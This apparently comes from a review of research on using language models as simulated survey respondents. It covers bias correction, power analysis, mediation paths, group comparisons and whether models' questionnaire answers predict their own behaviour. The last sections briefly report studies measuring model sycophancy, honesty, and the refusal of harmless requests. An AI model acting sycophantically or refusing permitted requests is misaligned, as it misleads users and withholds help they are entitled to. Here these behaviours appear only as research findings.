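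*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of the correction with 100 human answers to each of three American survey questions, on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. It used four language models and four methods of generating answers, two of which involved fine-tuning. Without correction, the simulated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correcting with a weight of 1 reduced precision as much as losing 32% to 43% of the respondents would. With a tuned weight, the errors were about 3% to 5%, and precision improved as much as it would from adding 1% to 7% more respondents.

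Most of the combined method's reduction in error comes from the 100 people's answers. If the simulated answers add at most 7% to the effective sample size on average, the human answers alone would have been almost as accurate.

Gains are similarly modest in larger surveys. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the correction to 83 opinion and health outcomes from two American surveys. They predicted each outcome from demographic and economic characteristics, and used census survey records on more than three million people as the larger group. The best language models increased the effective sample size by just under 3% on average, while conventional statistical models trained on earlier human answers increased it by 7% to 12%.

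Language models compare better with conventional models when there are few human answers to train on. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.44. A conventional model reached 0.33 after training on 100 people and 0.46 after training on 1,000. Health ratings were among the easiest outcomes to predict, though, so a language model might help less with a new motivation scale.

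When human answers are limited, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them for the correction and few or none for fine-tuning. The same answers should not be used for both. If a model has memorised them during training, its answers for those people match their real ones perfectly, and the correction is close to zero, however biased the model is for everyone else. This happened with the text version of Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned model. It gave the false claims an average accuracy rating of 1.57, and the correction raised this only to 1.58, while people's true average was 2.04.

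Some questions also need more human answers than others, because the model's errors on them vary more from person to person. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) develops a way to predict this variation and divide the human answers among questions accordingly.

The correction cannot fix problems in the human data. If unmotivated people declined to take part, or if participants flattered themselves, the corrected average will have the same bias.

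It also leaves the individual simulated answers as favourable and coherent as before, so a researcher who has corrected the average still can't use those answers as they are to study how traits are related. Each statistic needs its own correction. Suppose persistence and interest correlate at 0.75 among the 1,000 simulated respondents, at 0.74 among the counterparts and at 0.50 among the 100 people. A rough corrected correlation is 0.75 + (0.50 − 0.74) = 0.51. To find its margin of error, the researcher can repeat the calculation on many random resamples, keeping each person together with their counterpart. Precision may improve less than it does for an average. When Wei and Zhu corrected regression coefficients, which also measure relations between variables, the gains were usually smaller and less consistent.

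## Deciding what a simulated sample can support

A simulated sample can be useful without matching human answers in every respect. Almost any answers will do for checking that a scoring script runs, but a researcher who wants to report how many students lack motivation needs the low end of the motivation scores to be accurate. Readers can judge a study by working out which features of the answers its conclusion depends on and comparing those features with human data.

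### Cut-offs and prevalence

Suppose a university offers support to students who score below 2.6 on the motivation scale in the running example, and gives advanced projects to those who score above 4.0. The table assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed.

| Sample | Average | SD | Below 2.6 | Above 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.4 | 0.8 | 15.9% | 22.7% |
| Simulated respondents | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.01% | 59.9% |
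| Simulated respondents, average corrected | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The simulated sample contains almost none of the students who need support, and a researcher could easily generate 1,000 respondents without finding one. Correcting the average does not solve the problem, because the scores still vary too little, leaving too few students at both ends. After the correction, the sample underestimates the size of the highly motivated group, which it previously overestimated.

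Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues rule out using simulated answers in place of human data to estimate prevalence, the distribution of symptom severity, or how well a cut-off performs.

A few real answers can be better than any number of simulated ones. The simulated average in the example is off by 0.7 points however many respondents the researcher generates. The average of two randomly chosen people has a standard error of 0.57 points, so it would typically be closer. Even a biased human sample can be more accurate than the simulation. If 20 volunteers come from a group that is 0.3 points more motivated than the population, their average has a typical error of about 0.35 points. *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) compares six models with survey data on social values in four countries, and similarly suggests that even a small, skewed human sample may be more reliable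 than simulated data.

### Planning the size of a study

Researchers often use a pilot study to decide how many people to recruit, and simulated respondents look like a cheap pilot. Suppose a simulated pilot finds that students who took a study-skills course score 0.2 points higher on motivation than students who did not, and that this difference happens to be exactly right. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is:

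*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation (SD). With the simulated SD of 0.4, *d* is 0.50 and the formula gives about 63 people per group. With the human SD of 0.8, *d* is 0.25 and the formula gives about 250 per group.

A researcher who recruited 63 people per group would have only a 29% chance of detecting the difference. With groups of that size, the standard error is 0.14 points, so an observed difference must reach about 0.28 points to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore overstate the true difference of 0.2 points by about 40% or more.

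Compressed spread inflates the effect size only if the difference between the groups shrinks less than the spread does. If a model moved every answer halfway towards the overall average, the difference would shrink to 0.1 points and *d* would stay at 0.25. But in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit of Lithuanian employees, the spread was compressed, yet changing a persona's role still moved scores by about as much as real managers and non-managers differ.

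Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė advise researchers to use a statistical baseline instead of a language model for power calculations. A baseline fitted to human answers supplies a realistic spread, but it contains no information about the effect of an untested course. It is safer to combine a human SD, from an earlier study or a small pilot, with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The simulated difference can then serve as one guess among several.

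### Paths between constructs

Many motivation researchers study how one trait leads to another. Excess coherence in simulated answers distorts estimates of these relations even if the model reproduces the correlation between the underlying traits correctly. Suppose persistence and interest correlate at 0.60 among people, and a four-item scale measures each with an alpha of 0.73. Random error weakens the correlation between the two scale scores to 0.60 × 0.73 = 0.44. If simulated answers contain less error and alpha rises to 0.91, the scores correlate at 0.55. If the simulated answers also raise the correlation between the underlying traits to 0.80, the scores correlate at 0.73.

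Errors of this kind multiply in a mediation analysis, which estimates how strongly one variable is related to another through a third. The hypothesis in the original Lithuanian study was that favourable attitudes to change make employees more engaged, and that engagement improves their performance. Among the employees, the standardised paths were 0.42 from attitudes to engagement, and 0.39 from engagement to performance with attitudes held constant. The indirect effect is their product, 0.16.

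The median indirect effect in the audit's simulated samples was 0.42. If both paths were only 1.6 times too strong, their product would be 2.6 times too large. Five models gave indirect effects between 0.69 and 1.19. A value of 1.19 is mathematically possible only if attitudes and engagement correlate at about 0.77 or more, compared with 0.42 among people, so the two were close to indistinguishable in that model's answers.

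The direction was right in 36 of the 37 models, but a model that links every favourable quality to every other would also get it right. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore tested seven other paths whose indirect effects among the employees were statistically indistinguishable from zero. They ran each test on all 3,673 simulated respondents together, then on each model's respondents separately. They counted an effect as false if it was significant and larger than 0.10 in either direction. An asterisk marks the four paths that showed a false effect in the pooled data.

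| Path | People | All models pooled | Models with a false effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedication → behavioural attitudes to change → task performance | 0.04 | 0.13* | 10 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → absorption in work | 0.09 | 0.22* | 20 of 37 |
| Task performance → behavioural attitudes to change → counterproductive behaviour | −0.02 | −0.11* | 14 of 37 |
| Beliefs about change → feelings about change → task performance | 0.05 | 0.23* | 4 of 37 |
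| Attitudes to change overall → task performance → absorption in work | 0.02 | 0.08 | 17 of 37 |
| Feelings about change → counterproductive behaviour → behavioural attitudes to change | −0.03 | −0.03 | 6 of 37 |
| Feelings about change → task performance → behavioural attitudes to change | 0.01 | 0.06 | 5 of 37 |

The pooled results are a poor guide to a single model's results. The path from beliefs to task performance has the largest pooled effect, but only four models show it when analyzed separately. Pooling may create this effect because some models give higher scores than others on every scale. The pooled sample is also 14 times the size of the human one, and its respondents are not independent because all 37 models answered as the same 100 personas.

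The results for individual models are more useful. The median model produced two false effects out of a possible seven, and GPT-5.4 mini produced six. With a 5% error rate, chance alone would produce about one false effect for every three models. The path from beliefs to absorption may not be false, though, because the human estimate of 0.09 is compatible with a modest real effect that 263 people were too few to confirm. Even so, a researcher who used one of these models to search for pathways could expect to find some that human data do not support.

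### Predicting people's answers

Some researchers want to train a prediction rule on simulated answers and apply it to people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with a regression that predicts job performance from attitudes to change and work engagement. They fitted it to each language model's simulated respondents, then tested it on 30% of the real employees. For comparison, they also fitted it to the other 70%.

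They measured success with *R*², the share of the variance in performance that the predictions explain. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0, so a negative value means the predictions are less accurate than using the average.

The regression trained on people scored 0.28. Those trained on simulated respondents averaged −0.14, and 20 of the 37 scored below zero. Qwen 3.7 Plus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 matched the human benchmark. The test used only about 79 employees, so a researcher should confirm such a result on other people before using it to choose a model. Overall similarity to the human data predicted these scores only weakly. MiniMax M3 had the highest similarity score but scored −0.24 on this test.

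A negative *R*² does not necessarily mean that the model got the relations between the scales wrong. Suppose the regression has exactly the right slopes, but its predictions are all too high by *c* standard deviations of performance. Then:

*R*² = 0.28 − *c*²

A shift of 0.53 standard deviations reduces *R*² to zero. A shift of 0.88, the size of the positivity bias in the running example, would reduce it to −0.49. Excess coherence can also lower *R*² by making the slopes too steep. If the average is right but both slopes are twice as steep as they should be, *R*² is again zero.

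The remedy depends on which error is responsible. To find out, the researcher can subtract the average error from every prediction and recalculate *R*². If *R*² improves greatly, a small human sample could fix most of the problem. If it barely changes, the relations are wrong or too strong.

### Comparing groups

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed the personas' education and gender as well as their roles, one field at a time. The table gives the average size of the resulting change across 12 scale scores, in human SDs.

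| Field changed | Average shift | Range across models | Real difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role (manager or not) | 0.49 | 0.18–0.98 | 0.46 |
| Education (university or secondary) | 0.33 | 0.14–0.64 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 | 0.11 |

The results for role are among the best evidence for simulated samples. The shift matched the direction of the human difference in 99.6% of the combinations of model and scale, and it was about the right size on average, so the models did not greatly exaggerate how managers answer.

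However, researchers usually work with one model, and individual models were much less accurate. If the true difference is 0.46, a study needs about 74 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A researcher who relied on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which produced a shift of 0.98, would recruit only 16 per group. One who relied on Llama 4 Maverick, which produced a shift of 0.18, would recruit about 485. These shifts are averages over 12 scales, and errors on single scales can be larger. On contextual performance, which covers behavior such as helping colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite moved scores by 1.38 human SDs, while the real groups differed by 0.64.

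The two columns also measure slightly different things. Real managers differ from other employees in age, experience and education as well as role, and the human difference includes the effects of all of these. The experiment changed only the role. A model whose answers shift by the full human difference when only the role changes may therefore overstate the effect of the role. In a complete simulated sample, the effects of age and education would be added to that shift.

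Gender is a useful negative control. The real difference of 0.11, though larger than the simulated shift, is almost exactly what chance would produce with about 200 women and 63 men if the groups did not differ. None of the 12 human gender differences was significant. The models' shifts matched the direction of the human estimates only half the time, no better than guessing. Some models still responded consistently to gender, though the average shift was small. The largest shift on any one scale was 0.27 human SDs, enough to mislead someone checking a questionnaire for gender bias.

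### What simulated samples do well

The best-supported use of a simulated sample is finding the likely direction of an effect. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider simulated respondents with detailed personas good enough for this in a pilot study. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes replacing an experiment's participants with language models while keeping the design and analysis the same. Some models reproduced the direction of the human results and the interactions between conditions, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), larger studies also find that models recover some effects and their directions but have more trouble with interactions.

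Getting the direction of an effect right is less impressive when the direction is easy to guess. Most people, for example, would expect engaged employees to report better performance. A fair test should also include effects that surprised experts and effects that turned out to be absent. When Vogelsmeier and colleagues tested five models, the simulated students did badly on a less obvious relation. Three of the models linked test anxiety with greater use of learning strategies.

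Agreement between several models is not independent confirmation either. In the audit, models' answers resembled one another's about as closely as they resembled people's (average similarity scores of 0.73 and 0.71). Averaging the 37 models' answers for each persona produced a sample less like the human one than any single model's, with a score of 0.56. Averaging reduces the differences between respondents but keeps the errors that the models share.

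Simulated answers can also help improve a questionnaire before anyone fills it in. Villarreal-Zegarra and colleagues describe a study in which Liu and colleagues used six models as test-takers. Some of the estimates of the items' properties correlated highly with estimates from people, although the models varied much less in ability than people do. Such estimates may be good enough to spot a faulty item or decide which items to pilot first. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses models' written reasoning to check whether personas from different demographic groups interpret a question as its author intended. A misreading found this way is worth investigating even if the model's ratings are useless, though people may misread the question in ways the models don't.

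Another modest use is testing the planned analysis, which doesn't require the simulated data to resemble human answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* suggests generating datasets that break the researcher's assumptions, such as ones whose variables correlate far more strongly than expected. If the analysis gives a confident but wrong answer on such data, the researcher can fix it before recruiting anyone.

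#### Needs and values

In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o take on a wide range of personas and answer questionnaires on basic psychological needs and human values. They conclude that the model has implicit theories of how different people would answer and applies them consistently to both an established scale and a new one.

*Beyond Words*, Symanto's summary of the study, describes 7,290 personas that combined demographic facts with levels of the Big Five traits. The established scale has 24 items on autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three basic needs in self-determination theory. GPT-4o's answers formed the same six factors as human answers from four countries, with every item on the right factor. The researchers then added needs for excitement and for connection to something larger than oneself. The extended 40-item scale formed ten clean factors,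 with a comparative fit index of 0.998.

The structure of the new items is hard to explain by memory of published results, so it is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell the needs apart. It is weaker evidence that the answers resemble people's, since a model can group clearly worded items by meaning alone. Human data rarely fit a ten-factor model almost perfectly, so the excellent fit may be a sign that the answers are too coherent.

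The answers matched the expected relations less closely where the wording made those relations less obvious. GPT-4o reproduced seven of the nine expected compatibilities between values, but only seven of the 12 expected conflicts. Cultural background made almost no difference to the answers. The study therefore supports using GPT-4o to explore how a needs questionnaire might be organised, but not to compare cultures.

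#### Whether reliable scores are valid

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most systematic argument that personality scores from language models can be reliable and valid. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests, and scored each item separately. They used 1,250 variations of the prompt, which included short personal descriptions, such as a liking for home improvement.

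*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (peer-reviewed version, 2025) required a model's answers to be internally consistent. The two questionnaires had to agree on each trait and distinguish it from the others, and the scores had to correlate with the related tests at least as strongly as people's do. Larger models trained to follow instructions did best. The researchers could also shape the scores with trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity, and the shaped traits appeared in social media posts the models wrote. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) cites the work as evidence that shaped personality scores can predict how a model performs other tasks.

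This is much stronger evidence than a high alpha alone, and it shows that some models can express an assigned personality consistently. But the standard was to match *or exceed* the human correlations, so excess coherence helps a model pass. The 11 related tests were also questionnaires, completed by the same model with the same prompts. If a model answers more favourably under some prompts than others, its scores on all the tests will rise and fall together. The posts are better evidence because they are not ratings, but a model told to be extremely friendly can follow that instruction in both a questionnaire and a post.

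Reliability limits how valid a score can be, but it does not show that the score is valid. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a scale with a reliability of 0.90 can correlate with an outcome at up to 0.95, or not at all. In the audit, most models answered consistently from run to run, yet their answers to "I don't like changes" were almost unrelated to those of the employees they were imitating.

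### When the scores are supposed to describe the model

Some studies use a questionnaire to describe the model itself, for example to find out whether it is honest or likely to flatter its users. These studies need answers that predict what the model does, whether or not they match human averages.

Han and colleagues compared the personality scores of 12 models with their behaviour on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction expected from research on people, which is about the share expected by chance.

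A defender of questionnaires could reply that the Big Five predict specific behaviour poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this objection on 11 models, using both the Big Five and questions about what the model intended to do in a particular task. Such questions predict people's behaviour with a correlation of about 0.47.

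The specific questions predicted the models' behaviour much better than the Big Five did. When a model answered them and then did the task in the same conversation, its answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.40 on average across the tasks on risk, honesty and sycophancy. Of 88 correlations between a Big Five trait and a task, only three were significant, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

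Most of the advantage depended on the shared conversation, though. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The models' stated intentions stayed fairly stable but their behaviour changed, which suggests that the earlier answers had acted as an instruction. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Overall, only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link across conversations. Personas made the models' self-descriptions more stable but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it.

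Replacing human questionnaires with one designed for language models may not make the answers better predictors of behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, developed a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests. Its 300 items formed five factors with alphas of at least 0.93, but the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of their behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. Four of the five correlations stayed near zero after correcting for the unreliability of the ratings, so the low correlations were not mainly due to the human raters.

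Motivation ratings provide evidence on the other side. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were stable when repeated and correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with the quality of the work. When a model later chose between two tasks in a separate session, it tended to pick the one it had rated higher. On pairs where it made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher.

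The correlation with quality needs caution because a language model did the grading. Contreras found that models' self-descriptions of their responsiveness agreed much better with language-model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). The choices are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a judge.

The two results are compatible because Contreras asked whether self-descriptions distinguish one model from another, while Nahum and colleagues asked whether a model's ratings distinguish one task from another. A model can rate coding above counting to a billion, and choose accordingly, just by responding to the task descriptions. Its ratings could then predict its choices without showing whether it is more motivated than another model.

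### Matching the use to the evidence

The table lists the main uses of simulated answers. The checks need human data unless otherwise noted, and the evidence may not apply to a different model or questionnaire.

| Use | What has to be right | Check to run | Present evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing scoring and analysis code | The answer format and a known correct result | Plant a known effect and see whether the analysis recovers it; no human data needed | Suitable, though simpler artificial data often work as well |
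| Screening draft items | Which items confuse people or fail to separate them | Compare the flagged items with interviews and a small human pilot | Promising for obvious faults; weak for missing extreme answers |
| Predicting the direction of an effect | The sign of the effect, and its absence where there is none | Include known effects, surprising ones and nulls | Often right for expected effects; false effects are common |
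| Choosing a sample size | The difference in scale points and the human SD | Take the SD from people and try several plausible differences | Poor when the SD or the effect size comes from the model |
| Comparing groups | The size of each group difference | Change one persona field at a time and report shifts in human SDs | About right for role on average; individual models vary widely |
| Estimating prevalence or setting cut-offs | The distribution near the cut-off | Compare the shares above and below it in held-out people | Poor |
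| Studying how traits are related | Correlations within and between scales | Test paths that are absent in people, as well as expected ones | Poor; indirect effects are typically much too large |
| Predicting people's scores | The average and the slopes | Test on held-out people, with and without correcting the average | Usually poor; 4 of 37 models matched human training data |
| Adding precision to a human survey | Correlation between people and their simulated counterparts | Apply a statistical correction and compare its margin of error with that of the human answers alone | Sound when done properly, but the gains are usually small |
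| Replacing a human sample | Every property that the analysis uses | Repeat the full analysis on people | Not supported |
| Describing the model itself | A link between its answers and its behaviour | Measure both in separate conversations, with human ratings where judgement is needed | Weak for general traits; better for some specific tasks |
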